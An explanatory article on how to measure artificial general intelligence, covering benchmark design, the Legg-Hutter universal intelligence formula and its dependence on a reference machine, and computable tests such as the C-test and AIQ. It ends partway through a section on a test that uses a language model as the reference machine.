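# Measuring artificial general intelligence: what makes a benchmark valid, reliable, trustworthy and computable

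## What a benchmark for general intelligence has to do

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine with roughly the breadth of ability of a human. Researchers disagree about what the term should cover, and therefore about how to tell whether such a machine exists. The usual test is a benchmark, which consists of a fixed set of tasks, or a program that generates them, and a rule for scoring a system on them. Many benchmarks test a particular skill, such as coding. General intelligence is harder to test, because the score has to indicate how well a system would do on tasks outside the benchmark.

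No benchmark for AGI is generally accepted. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI*, a review by a scholarly association for the field, concluded this in September 2026, after executives at Nvidia and OpenAI had announced the arrival of AGI without naming a definition or a test. Even for ordinary benchmarks, consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible AI evaluation are only beginning to emerge, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 notice from the US standards agency.

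### Where the term came from

The first known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997), which argued that fully automated weapons production would destabilise any confrontation between rough equals. Gubrud used the term for AI systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and can take a human's place in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations", such as running a mine, flying an aeroplane or planning a battle. The systems did not have to be conscious or work like a brain.

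The term spread from another source, a book on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond, edited by Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin. Goertzel thought its provisional title, "Real AI", was too controversial, so he asked friends for alternatives. Shane Legg, an AI researcher who had worked for him, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel dates this to "2002 or so" in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, while *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper that Legg co-wrote, dates it to 2001. Neither Goertzel nor Legg knew of Gubrud's paper at the time. The book's definition gave more weight to learning. An AGI could solve varied complex problems, and could also learn to solve problems it knew nothing about when it was built.

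Goertzel questions the word "general", arguing that no real system will ever be totally general because each will be better at some kinds of problem than at others, though one system can still be more general than another. If he is right, generality is a matter of degree, and anyone who wants to measure it has to specify what a more general system has more of.

The proposals fall into three families. The first measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) defines intelligence this way, and its formula covers every environment that a computer could simulate. The second measures learning efficiency, or how little experience a system needs to learn an unfamiliar task. The ARC-AGI series of puzzles and games is based on this idea. The third compares a system with people across a list of mental abilities. Burnell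 and colleagues name ten, from perception to social cognition.

### The parts of a benchmark

Benchmarks for general intelligence all have the same components, whichever definition of intelligence they are based on. Even an exam of 500 arithmetic problems has all of them, though it would be a poor test of general intelligence.

A benchmark's items, the individual problems, limit what a system can show. An exam of two-digit additions cannot distinguish a system that can do nothing harder from one that can also do long division. Once the leading systems all score near the top, the exam is saturated and no longer ranks them. An item's format can also raise or lower the scores of both people and AI systems for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. Burnell and colleagues therefore want each ability tested through several formats, such as multiple choice and open response.

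The task distribution determines how likely each kind of task is to come up, and so how much it counts. If nine in ten problems on an arithmetic exam are additions, the exam mostly tests addition, and no rule of arithmetic gives a better proportion. Legg and Hutter see the same difficulty in human intelligence tests, where the balance between logic puzzles and language varies from test to test and depends partly on the culture and theoretical views of each test's designers.

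The scoring rule turns an answer into a number. A program can grade arithmetic by checking for an exact match. An essay or a business plan needs a judge, which is now often another language model. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, warns that automating grading can push evaluators towards whatever a machine can grade easily, at the expense of what they set out to measure. It recommends checking automatic grades against human ones on a representative sample.

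The harness is the software around the model that sets its tools, its memory between steps and its instructions. In the arithmetic exam, the harness determines whether the model has a calculator. The harness can matter more than the choice of model. AGI Society reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved the model's reasoning between requests. Both scores measure the model and its harness together. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, but they concede that by the same logic a person becomes more intelligent when they pick up a calculator.

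A score of 70% means little without a human baseline, which shows how people do on the same problems. Burnell and colleagues propose testing a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, using the same instructions, response format and tools as the machine. The system's result is the percentage of the sample that it outperforms. The choice of sample affects this result considerably, since a system could outperform 90% of these adults at arithmetic and still do worse than every accountant. Legg and Hutter object more fundamentally to scores that, like IQ, place a test-taker relative to a group. They prefer an absolute scale because machines may differ from one another by many orders of magnitude and the spread changes with the technology.

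Finally, a system's ranking can depend on how the benchmark combines scores. Suppose an exam has ten parts. System A gets 100 on nine of them and 0 on division, while system B gets 85 on all ten. A ranks higher if the benchmark uses the average (90 to 85), but B ranks higher if it uses the lowest score (85 to 0). An average lets a system make up for a complete gap with strength elsewhere, which is odd in a test of generality. Burnell and colleagues' approach is closer to using the lowest score. They keep their ten faculties separate in a profile and treat a score below the human median on even one as a significant weakness.

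### Validity, reliability, trustworthiness and computability

A benchmark can have all these parts and still produce a score that nobody should use. Two of the criteria for judging a score, validity and reliability, come from psychologists and educational researchers, who developed them long ago for tests of people. Their standard reference is the *Standards for Educational & Psychological Testing* (2014), which the American Educational Research Association (AERA) publishes with two other American bodies. The other two criteria, trustworthiness and computability, need more attention when the test-taker is a company's product and the definition of intelligence may be a mathematical formula.

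The oldest concern is validity, which the psychologist Truman Kelley described in 1927 as whether "a test really measures what it purports to measure". *Tracing the evolution of validity in educational measurement* quotes this line as typical of the period. Testers now define validity more carefully, as the degree to which evidence supports a particular interpretation of a score. For example, a score on the 500 arithmetic problems may be valid as a measure of arithmetic skill, but it is not valid as a measure of general intelligence, because a pocket calculator gets full marks.

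The mistake is understandable because basic arithmetic does appear in the Wechsler tests, which are among the most widely used intelligence tests for adults. It belongs there because people who do well on one kind of mental task tend to do well on others, so arithmetic is some evidence of a person's other abilities, though not of a calculator's. Legg and Hutter note that people once regarded memory and calculation as hallmarks of human intelligence, but that both are trivial for a machine. Evidence that supports an interpretation of human scores therefore doesn't automatically support the same interpretation of machine scores.

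The exam is worthless as a test of general intelligence, even though it does well on the other criteria. It is computable because a program can generate and mark it in a moment, reliable because the calculator gets the same score every time, and trustworthy because anyone who doubts the result can run it again themselves.

Reliability is the degree to which a score stays the same when someone repeats the measurement under equivalent conditions. Suppose an exam is meant to measure only arithmetic and has five problems, newly drawn for each sitting. If a system answers a proportion p of such problems correctly, and its successes are independent of one another, its score on n problems has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). For a system that gets 70% right in the long run, the standard deviation is about 2 percentage points with 500 problems and about 20 with five. The same system could easily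 score 40% at one sitting and 100% at the next. Using the same five problems each time would not remove all of this variation, because language models usually have some randomness in their answers. Burnell and colleagues note that repeated runs of one task can give wildly different results, especially when the task has many steps.

A benchmark can be reliable without being valid, since an answer key with mistakes in it gives consistently wrong scores. But validity depends partly on reliability. If a system's score can move 20 points by luck, it supports few conclusions about the system, even if the problems suit the benchmark's purpose.

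A reported score is trustworthy to the extent that people other than the developer have good reason to believe it. Suppose the developer runs the full 500-problem exam in private and publishes only a single number. The number may be correct, but outsiders can't tell whether the developer ran the exam once or reported the best of forty attempts, whether the harness included a calculator, or whether the problems had appeared in the system's training data, which is known as contamination.

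Burnell and colleagues recommend private, held-out items and an independent third-party audit of both tasks and results. NIST began a programme along these lines in July 2026. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, the programme withholds its test data from developers and will begin with vision-language models in quantum science, genomics and public-safety video. But keeping the items private also prevents outsiders from judging what the test measures, so they have to take the examiner's word that it is valid.

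The last requirement is that the score be computable, meaning that some procedure for obtaining it always finishes. Scores on an ordinary arithmetic exam are computable, but a small change to the exam can make that untrue. The exam could instead ask whether polynomial equations, such as x³ + y³ + z³ = 42, have solutions in whole numbers, including negative ones. Each question has a yes-or-no answer, but mathematicians completed a proof in 1970 that no single procedure can find it for all such equations. An examiner who draws equations freely from the whole range therefore has no method that is sure to complete the answer key. Every system has a true score on this exam, but there is no general way to work it out. Legg and Hutter acknowledge a related defect in their own measure, which depends on the length of the shortest program for each environment, a quantity that no procedure can compute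 in general.

A score can be computable in principle but take too long to compute in practice. An exam that covered every multiplication of two twenty-digit numbers would have about 8 × 10³⁹ items, and a computer marking a billion of them a second would need more than 10²³ years. Evaluators can mark a random sample instead, but the score then has the sampling error given by the formula above. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science treats this trade-off as a routine part of test design, in which evaluators choose the number of items and repeat trials by weighing statistical power against their budget.

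### Why the Turing test does not serve as a measure

In 1950, Alan Turing proposed what is now the best-known test of machine intelligence. Under this test, we should call a computer intelligent if human judges cannot tell it from a person in typed conversation. The test avoids the problem of defining intelligence, but because it produces only a pass or a fail, it cannot measure how far a failing machine is from passing or rank two machines that both pass.

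One could grade the Turing test by counting how often judges pick the machine as the human. At 50%, the judges are guessing. A higher score only shows that the machine seemed more human than the people it was compared with, so the score can't measure capability beyond that point. Legg and Hutter describe another fix, which replaces the conversation with text compression, because a system that predicts text well can also compress it. In 2007, the best programs needed about 1.5 bits per character of English, and people needed about 1. Compression provides a numerical scale that a computer can calculate, but it is unclear whether a powerful compressor would easily become a general-purpose intelligence.

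The verdict also depends on the judges. Legg and Hutter mention a person who failed a Turing test because, one judge said, "no human being would have that amount of knowledge about Shakespeare". Judges are looking for humanness, so a machine has to hide any ability that people lack. A system with full marks on the 500 arithmetic problems would be more likely to pass if it answered slowly and got a few of them wrong.

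## Intelligence as success across all computable environments

Legg and Hutter define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They drew this from psychologists' definitions of human intelligence, and most of those they quote in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (2006) describe someone pursuing a goal in surroundings they do not fully know. Their formula expresses each part of this definition mathematically.

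### How the formula works

An environment is an interactive task. In each round it sends the agent an observation and a reward, and the agent responds with an action. Legg and Hutter illustrate this with a game in which the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation, and the reward is a dollar for a correct guess and nothing for a wrong one. With fair coins, the best guess is always one head. If each coin lands heads 90% of the time, two heads come up in 81% of rounds, and an intelligent agent would notice this and switch to guessing two.

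Agents learn what to do from rewards rather than instructions, because instructions would exclude any agent without language. Legg and Hutter borrowed this method from animal training, where a dog works out from the treats which trick its trainer wants. Every agent's goal is to collect reward, but each environment has its own rule for what earns it. Almost any task fits this format. A chess environment, for example, can give a reward for a win.

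Formally, an agent π is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action, based on everything that has happened so far. An environment μ is a similar rule for observations and rewards. The definition doesn't depend on how the agent works inside, so π could be a neural network, a person at a keyboard or an enormous table of prepared answers.

When an agent's rewards in one environment are added up, its rank against other agents can depend on how many rounds are counted. Suppose one agent earns 0.9 a round from the start, while another earns 0.2 a round during 80 rounds of exploration and 1.0 a round after that. After 100 rounds the first agent leads by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 rounds the second leads by 936 to 900. Researchers usually handle this by discounting later rewards, but each discount rate would give a different definition of intelligence. Legg and Hutter instead admit only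 environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. The value of agent π in environment μ, written V(π, μ), is the agent's expected total reward, which lies between 0 and 1.

The coin game breaks this rule if it pays a dollar a round forever. It satisfies the rule if a correct guess pays 1/2 in the first round, 1/4 in the second, 1/8 in the third and so on. With fair coins, an agent that always guesses one head then has a value of 0.5, and one that always guesses two heads has a value of 0.25. The time preference remains, but it is now part of the environment, which offers half of the total reward in the first round.

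A cap on reward looks odd if the environment is the real universe, which follows no such rule. Legg and Hutter reply that the universe contains no rewards. Rewards, like pain in people, come from a goal system that interprets the state of the world, and the cap applies to that system.

The "wide range of environments" in their definition is every environment that a computer could simulate, including games of chance, meaning that a program can calculate the probability of each response. A wider range would include environments that have no finite description, and no known law of physics requires such environments.

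Computable environments cannot all count equally, because there are infinitely many of them and equal weights would add up to infinity. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple environments, following Occam's razor, which prefers the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Intelligence tests already depend on this principle. The expected continuation of 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers and continues with 58. An agent that favours simple explanations should do well on average, which requires giving simple environments more weight.

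To measure simplicity they use Kolmogorov complexity, written K, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces an object on a chosen computer, the reference machine. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it. A long string of coin flips almost certainly has high complexity, because there is usually no shorter way to produce it than to write it out. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so an environment of complexity K has the weight 2^(−K). The full formula is

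Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where Υ (upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence and the sum runs over all computable environments μ that respect the cap on reward. The machine's programs are coded so that none is the beginning of another, which keeps the total weight to 1 or less. The score therefore lies between 0 and 1 as well.

An environment can be complex without being difficult. It might respond to the agent in intricate ways and still give the full reward whatever the agent does. Legg and Hutter weight environments by complexity rather than difficulty because Occam's razor concerns how simple a model of the environment is, not how hard it is to earn reward there.

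The formula ranks some familiar systems sensibly. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue has a very high value in one fairly complex environment and a low value nearly everywhere else, so its overall score is very low. A basic learner that records which action has brought the most reward after each observation scores higher, because it can exploit simple patterns in many environments. It is less clear how humans rank, but Legg and Hutter suggest that they may not score much higher than some learning algorithms, since much of the brain is specialised for processing input from the human senses.

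AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier, gets the highest score. It starts by giving each environment a probability equal to its weight, 2^(−K). After every observation, it revises these probabilities and chooses the action with the highest expected future reward across all the environments it might be in. An agent's universal intelligence is its expected reward when the environment is drawn with those starting probabilities, so no agent can beat AIXI on this measure. However, AIXI needs the exact value of K, so no computer can run it.

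### Why nobody can compute the score

No program can calculate the complexity K of every string. Suppose one could. A programmer could then write a second program that goes through all strings in order of length, calculates K for each, and prints the first one whose K exceeds a million bits. This program would contain the code for calculating K, a short loop and the number one million. If it were 10,000 bits long, it would print a string that no program of a million bits or fewer can print, which is a contradiction. If the code for K were longer than a million bits, a larger threshold would lead to the same contradiction, because the threshold grows much faster than the number of bits needed to write it down.

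Trying every program does not solve the problem. To show that a 50-bit program is the shortest one for a string, an examiner has to rule out every shorter program, and some of those run forever. Even after a year, the examiner cannot tell whether a program that is still running will ever print the string. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can settle this question for all programs. The search can therefore find upper limits on K, but in general it cannot confirm that a limit is the true value.

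Programs that never finish can also disrupt the test itself, because an environment may stop responding in the middle of a round. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, add that there is no practical way to know whether a program will stay within the cap on total reward. An examiner therefore cannot correctly list the environments that belong in the sum.

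Although there are infinitely many environments, their weights add up to a finite total, so a finite set of environments determines the score to any desired accuracy. But an examiner would need to know K to tell when the set was large enough. A computer running forever could produce estimates that approach the true score, but with no guarantee at any point of how close they were.

Legg and Hutter accept all this and distinguish a definition from a test. They compare intelligence with randomness. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no pattern a computer could use to compress it. This is also impossible to check completely, so in practice they look for a long list of common patterns. If that list were the definition, someone could construct a sequence with an obvious pattern missing from the list, and it would count as random. Legg and Hutter would rather keep a strong definition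 and improve the tests. Legg and Veness later built one such test, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, which runs agents on a random sample of programs.

This defence works only if there is a definite true score for the tests to approach. The comparison with randomness is weaker here, because the true score also depends on the choice of reference machine.

### How the reference machine can reverse a ranking

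A program's length depends on the language it is written in. Legg and Veness give the example of a reference machine that resembles Lisp, a programming language built around lists. Environments with a list structure have short programs on this machine, so they carry more weight, and developers can raise their agent's score by making it good at lists. If the machine resembles Prolog, a language built around logical rules, improving the agent's logic would help more.

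Suppose, for example, that one game rewards an agent for alternating between two buttons and has a complexity of 3 bits on machine U. A second game rewards it for pressing a button only in rounds whose number is prime, and has a complexity of 10 bits. (Real complexities would be larger.) Agent A earns the full reward of 1 in the alternation game and nothing in the prime game, and agent B does the opposite. The two agents do equally well in all other environments.

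On machine U, the alternation game has a weight of 2⁻³, or 0.125, and the prime game 2⁻¹⁰, or about 0.001. A gains 128 times as much from the two games as B does.

A second machine, U′, runs every program as U does, except that it produces the prime game whenever U would produce the alternation game, and vice versa. U′ can still compute everything that U can, and every other environment has the same complexity on both machines.

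| | Machine U | Machine U′ |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity of the alternation game | 3 bits | 10 bits |
| Complexity of the prime game | 10 bits | 3 bits |
| What A gains from the two games | 0.125 | 0.001 |
| What B gains from the two games | 0.001 | 0.125 |

The ranking reverses, although neither agent has changed. Nothing in the formula says which machine is the right one.

The invariance theorem limits how much Kolmogorov complexity depends on the choice of universal machine. Any universal machine can imitate any other by using a fixed program, a kind of compiler. If the compilers between two machines are at most c bits long, the complexity of any object differs by at most c bits between them. For a million-bit file, a difference of 7 bits is negligible.

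However, the intelligence formula uses K as an exponent, so a difference of c bits can multiply or divide an environment's weight by 2^c, which is 128 for 7 bits and about 10³⁰ for 100 bits. If c is 7, the theorem still guarantees that an agent scoring 0.5 on one machine scores at least 0.5/128, or about 0.004, on the other, but this bound is too loose to ensure that agents keep the same ranking. Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that changing the machine could alter the relative intelligence of agents, though they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple machines.

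Hibbard (2009), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, showed that the measure can be unbiased only if the reference machine is restricted in some way. The proof constructs a machine that favours any chosen environment. To favour chess, for example, the machine produces the chess environment when it receives the one-bit program "1", and runs any other program only if ten zeros come first. Chess then has a weight of 1/2, while all other environments together have a weight of at most 1/1,024. An agent's universal intelligence on this machine is half its value at chess, plus less than 0.001 for everything else it can do. Deep Blue, which Legg and Hutter had used as an example of very low universal intelligence, would score close to the top.

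### Leike and Hutter's theorems

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proved much stronger results. It allows a slightly wider class of environments and discounts later rewards explicitly, but its score has the same form as the original measure, which Hutter co-authored.

The whole weighted collection of environments can be treated as a single environment, called the universal mixture and written ξ (xi). It works like a lottery that draws an environment according to the weights and places the agent in it, though the agent isn't told which one it is in. The agent's intelligence is its expected reward from this lottery. Changing the reference machine changes the weights, and therefore the odds of drawing each environment.

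The proofs rest on a lemma about mixing. A distribution that picks any one computable environment 99.9% of the time, and otherwise draws from any universal mixture, is itself a universal mixture, because every environment still has some chance of being picked. Someone who is free to choose the machine can therefore put nearly all of the weight on one environment of their own design.

Leike and Hutter use this freedom to construct what they call a dogmatic prior. They start with any computable policy π, a complete rule for what to do in every situation, and design an environment ν (nu) around it. As long as the agent does what π would do, ν behaves exactly like the original mixture ξ. The first time the agent does anything else, ν gives zero reward for ever, which they call going to hell. They then combine ν and ξ as ½ν + (ε/2)ξ, where ε is a small number such as 0.01.

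If AIXI starts with these odds and has followed π so far, its observations cannot distinguish ν from ξ, because both have made identical predictions. The odds are still 1 to 0.01, so AIXI is about 99% sure that it is in ν. If it departs from π, it will get nothing in ν and at most 1 in ξ, so it can expect at most 0.01/1.01, or about 0.0099. If it keeps to π, it can expect whatever π earns in ξ. As long as that is more than 0.01, keeping to π is the only optimal action. AIXI therefore never tries the alternative and never finds out that the threat was empty.

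This also explains why AIXI has no invariance theorem of its own. Leike and Hutter point out that in pure prediction, the theorem limits how many errors a change of machine can add. A system that predicts the next symbol of a sequence sees the correct symbol afterwards, whatever it guessed, so evidence gradually outweighs a bad starting assumption. An agent, however, sees only the results of the actions it takes, so its starting assumptions can stay wrong forever if they keep it from trying something.

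Because of discounting, rewards in the distant future count for almost nothing, so AIXI only has to copy π for a certain number of rounds to earn nearly as much as π in every environment. A small enough ε ensures that it copies π for that long.

For any computable policy, one can choose a reference machine on which its score is arbitrarily close to the maximum. One of Leike and Hutter's examples is the policy of doing nothing. The dogmatic machine puts this policy near the top by ensuring that every agent that behaves differently earns very little, without increasing what the policy itself earns.

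AIXI can score near the bottom if, for example, the measure is kept fixed and AIXI is built with a different machine. Some computable policies score almost as badly as any agent can, since a table of prepared moves can imitate the worst possible agent for all the rounds that noticeably affect the score. An AIXI that is dogmatic about such a policy will score equally badly.

The other way is to leave AIXI unchanged and rig the measure against it, which requires knowing only AIXI's first move. If that move is "left", one can give 99.9% of the weight to an environment where starting with "left" leads to no reward forever and starting with any other move leads to full reward forever. AIXI then scores at most 0.001, while any agent that starts with another move scores at least 0.999, whatever it does afterwards.

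Leike and Hutter also describe a machine on which every policy gets the same score, which is also the highest, provided that only a fixed number of rounds count. Every program on this machine begins with a random key that scrambles the agent's actions before the environment receives them, so averaged over all the keys, the actions make no difference.

AIXI keeps the top score on its own machine. But Leike and Hutter conclude that Legg-Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective" without an independent reason to prefer one machine, and that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence.

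### The weight of simple environments

*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (Alexander, 2019) objects to the measure even with the machine fixed. Almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, because only finitely many have less, yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on how it does in those of 100 bits or fewer. The exact cut-off varies with the machine. Legg and Veness found that programs of ten symbols or fewer made up slightly under 40% of the environments on the machine they tested. Many of the environments with 30-symbol programs already looked incomprehensible to them, so environments that are simple in this sense are not necessarily trivial, at least for people.

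The objection still matters, because a finite set of environments determines nearly all of the score on any machine. Hibbard points out that a few lucky moves early in simple environments could give a weaker agent a lead that a stronger one cannot make up in difficult environments, where the weights are tiny. Hibbard also questions the use of Occam's razor, which justifies giving short programs more weight when an agent is looking for an explanation of what it sees. This measure instead uses programs as test questions, and longer ones tend to be harder, so they arguably deserve more weight.

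No weighting can follow that advice fully. If infinitely many environments have positive weights with a finite total, the weights must shrink towards zero, so all but finitely many environments count for very little. Restricting the measure to finite environments and weighting them equally does not solve the problem either, because under certain conditions every agent then gets the same score, which is known as a no-free-lunch result.

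Alexander avoids weights by counting each environment as a vote for whichever of two agents earns more reward in it, regardless of the margin. A mathematical object called an ultrafilter determines which sets of environments are large enough to win. The resulting comparisons are transitive, so if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. But different ultrafilters can rank the same two agents differently, and mathematicians have proved that nobody can write down an explicit example of the kind Alexander needs. The method therefore replaces the choice of a machine with the choice of an ultrafilter, which is even harder to make.

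### Whether a natural machine solves the problem

Defenders of the measure can reply that these reference machines were all deliberately built to cause problems. Legg and Veness accept that bad reference machines exist, but they expected a fairly simple and natural one to behave sensibly. They tested this with BF, a programming language with only eight symbols. Agents that they expected to be more intelligent did score higher when given enough time to learn, and small changes to the machine, such as a different number of symbols on its tape, left the results much the same. BF was the first machine they tried, which makes it less likely that they had picked a favourable one. But they tried no others except close variants of BF, and they describe the result as a single data point. It gives little evidence about what would happen with a very different but equally natural language.

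Legg and Veness also expected very powerful agents such as AIXI to score well on any machine if they could first practise on sample environments. Leike and Hutter's theorems allow no such practice. Practice would help an agent unlearn a bad starting assumption, but it would not settle which environments the test should favour.

A natural machine could be one that resembles the real world. Legg and Veness consider a complex machine with three-dimensional space and basic physics built in, so that a problem's weight would reflect how often it comes up in reality. Hibbard prefers an ordinary programming language with numerical operations, because people describe the physical world largely in numbers. Either choice might make the score more useful but would give up some of the neutrality that Legg and Hutter hoped to get by basing the measure on computation alone.

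Attempts to define naturalness mathematically have not yet succeeded. Leike and Hutter describe one by the physicist Markus Müller, who tried to rate machines by how easily they imitate one another but proved that no stable set of such ratings exists. Another idea is to accept only machines that have short compilers to and from some standard machine. Someone would have to choose the standard, and the rule may not exclude the bad machines. Leike and Hutter estimate that the dogmatic machine with ε = 0.01 needs only about 7 extra bits to imitate the ordinary machine they built it from. The compiler in the other direction must also describe the favoured policy, but that description is short for a policy as simple as doing nothing.

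## Versions of the universal measure that can be computed

Universal intelligence is uncomputable because no procedure can find the shortest program for every environment, or tell which programs will keep responding. An examiner can avoid both obstacles by settling for less than the original definition. The first test to do this is older than the definition, and the latest appeared in October 2026. All of these tests still need a reference machine.

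### Levin's Kt and the C-test

The computer scientist Leonid Levin devised a variant of Kolmogorov complexity that avoids the halting problem by counting a program's running time as well as its length:

Kt(x) = min [ℓ(p) + log₂ τ(p)]

Here p is any program that produces the object x, ℓ(p) is its length in bits and τ(p) is the number of steps it takes. A 20-bit program that takes 1,024 steps has a total of 20 + log₂ 1,024 = 30. A 25-bit program that takes 8 steps has a total of 25 + log₂ 8 = 28, so it beats the shorter program.

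The time term makes the search finite. Suppose a program that just prints x has a total of 50. Any program with a lower total must be shorter than 50 bits and finish in fewer than 2⁵⁰ steps. An examiner can therefore run every program shorter than 50 bits for up to 2⁵⁰ steps and take the lowest total. The examiner can abandon any program still running after that, because its total would be too high even if it eventually finished.

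Kt also measures how hard it is to find a program for x with no idea where to look. The most general way to search is to run all programs side by side, halving a program's share of the time for each extra bit of length. This search finishes running program p after about 2^ℓ(p) × τ(p) steps. The base-2 logarithm of that number is ℓ(p) + log₂ τ(p), so each additional bit of Kt doubles the work.

José Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado built a test on these ideas in 1998. In the C-test (the C stands for comprehension), the test-taker sees a series of letters and must continue it, as in many IQ tests. Each series comes from a program in a very small programming language, and its difficulty depends on the shortest program an exhaustive search can find that generates it.

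Every series has more than one possible continuation, as the polynomial that follows 2, 4, 6, 8 with 58 showed. The C-test therefore admits a series only if all the programs of near-minimal length that produce the visible letters agree on the next one. *Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) calls this property unquestionability and gives two examples. The series a, b, c, a passes because every short program continues it with b. The series a, b, b, c, c fails because the rule "the nth letter n times" continues it with c, while "one a, then each letter twice" is about as short and continues it with d. The polynomial does not disqualify 2, 4, 6, 8, because a program that contains the polynomial's five coefficients is much longer than one that adds 2.

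Legg and Veness consider the C-test incomplete because it isn't interactive. The test-taker predicts but never acts, so it never has to explore. The exhaustive search also limits the test to short patterns, since establishing the complexity of a single 15-symbol program required running more than 2 trillion programs.

### The anytime test and its first trials

Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe restored interaction in 2010 with the anytime test. They wanted a test for any being or machine, from a robot to an extraterrestrial, that did not favour human abilities. The examiner draws a sample of environments and can stop at any moment, but a longer test gives a better estimate. They also proposed the score of an agent that acts at random as the scale's natural zero.

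In 2011 a group that included both of them gave tasks of this kind to people and a simple algorithm. According to Legg and Veness, each environment had three, six or nine randomly connected states, and the places that gave rewards or punishments moved along a fixed random path. The group estimated an environment's complexity by compressing a description of it with gzip, a common file-compression program.

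This takes little compute, but it gives up much of the universal measure. Environments made of a handful of randomly connected states are a tiny fraction of those a computer can simulate. gzip only detects repeated stretches of text, so it would find almost no pattern in the digits of π, although a short program can print them.

People did no better than Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a table of how much reward each action has tended to bring in each situation. Legg and Veness suspect this happened because the environments' structure was mostly random, which algorithms handle well compared with people. A defender of the universal measure could instead accept the result, since Legg and Hutter had already suggested that humans might not score much higher than some learning algorithms.

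The trial's results do not show which of these readings is correct, and this is a problem for any test meant to be free of human bias. If people and a lookup table get the same score, the usual response is to doubt the test, but that means judging the test by the human standard it was supposed to replace.

### The Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient

Legg and Veness went back to environments written in a universal language. Their Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ) gets the weights of the original formula without calculating any complexity. A computer picks the bits of a program at random until the program is complete, so a particular program of length ℓ comes up with probability 2^(−ℓ). Short programs come up more often, and a plain average over the sample gives them the extra weight:

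AIQ(π) = (1/N) × Σ V(π, pᵢ)

where p₁ to p_N are the sampled programs and V(π, pᵢ) is the reward that agent π collects in one trial with program pᵢ.

This differs slightly from the original weighting. Several programs can produce the same environment, and each makes it more likely to be selected, whereas Kolmogorov complexity depends only on the shortest. The examiner also learns only the length of one program for an environment, not the environment's Kolmogorov complexity.

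The examiner avoids the halting problem by discarding programs that need more than 1,000 steps to respond in any round. About 90% of programs stayed within this limit. The rule also discards some slow programs that would eventually have answered, but raising the limit had no measurable effect on the results.

AIQ also drops the cap on total reward, which nobody can check. Instead, it uses trials of a fixed length, with a reward between −100 and +100 in each round. Legg and Veness did not discount later rewards, because an agent has learned the most by the later rounds.

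The programs are written in BF, the eight-symbol language mentioned earlier. Its symbols move a pointer along a tape of numbered cells, raise or lower the number in the current cell, read an input, write an output, and start or end a loop. In each round the program receives the agent's recent actions as input. The first number it writes is the reward and the second is the observation. For example, the program ",.." reads the latest action and writes it twice. The reward then equals the action's number, so the agent should always choose the highest-numbered action.

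Legg and Veness added a symbol that writes a random number, so environments could involve chance. They also started each program with a bit that determines whether to reverse all its rewards. Since the two settings are equally likely, an agent that acts at random scores zero on average, as Hernández-Orallo and Dowe had proposed.

Random sampling brings sampling error, and simple averaging reduces it slowly. Legg and Veness used three statistical methods to get more precision from the same number of trials:

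- Stratified sampling divides the programs into groups by length and by the symbols they contain, then spends more trials on groups where scores vary widely and matter most to the total. It made the test about four times as efficient. It also halved the share of trials spent on programs of ten symbols or fewer, from almost 40% to 20%.
- Common random numbers means testing two agents on the same programs, so that neither benefits from an easier sample. The variance of the difference between two scores is the sum of their variances minus twice their covariance. If each score has a variance of 25, separate samples give the difference a variance of 50. If a shared sample produces a covariance of 20, the variance falls to 10.
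- Antithetic variates means running every program twice, once with its rewards reversed, so that some of the luck cancels out. For most agents this improved efficiency by a factor of less than 1.5.

They tested six kinds of agent, most of them on 10,000 sampled programs. With 100,000 rounds per trial, the ranking from lowest to highest was:

1. Random, which ignores everything and scores zero
2. Freq, which usually repeats the action with the best average reward so far
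3. Q(0), a basic form of Q-learning
4. Q(λ), a more general form of Q-learning
5. HLQ(λ), which also adjusts its own learning rate
6. MC-AIXI, a computable approximation of AIXI

This is the order that Legg and Veness expected. In shorter trials all the learning agents scored lower, and MC-AIXI fell in the ranking because it builds a more complex model of its environment and learns slowly at first. The ranking therefore depends on the length of the trial, which the theory does not specify. In the original formula, the environments determined this length through the cap on reward.

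Legg and Veness also tested different settings of MC-AIXI. Its score rose steadily as they let it plan more thoroughly, but the benefit of a longer memory seemed to level off at a depth of eight. A test that responds to such changes could help a developer improve an agent.

AIQ is practical to compute for small, fast algorithms, but much less so for people or large language models. At one action a second, a trial of 100,000 rounds takes about 28 hours, and 10,000 trials take almost 32 years.

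### A language model as the reference machine

Hernández-Orallo's new test, C-test ONE, returns to series but replaces the tiny programming language with a language model, so the program is now a prompt in ordinary English. "The kings and queens of England" is a short program for a model that can already produce the list, whereas a program in a minimal language would have to spell out every name.

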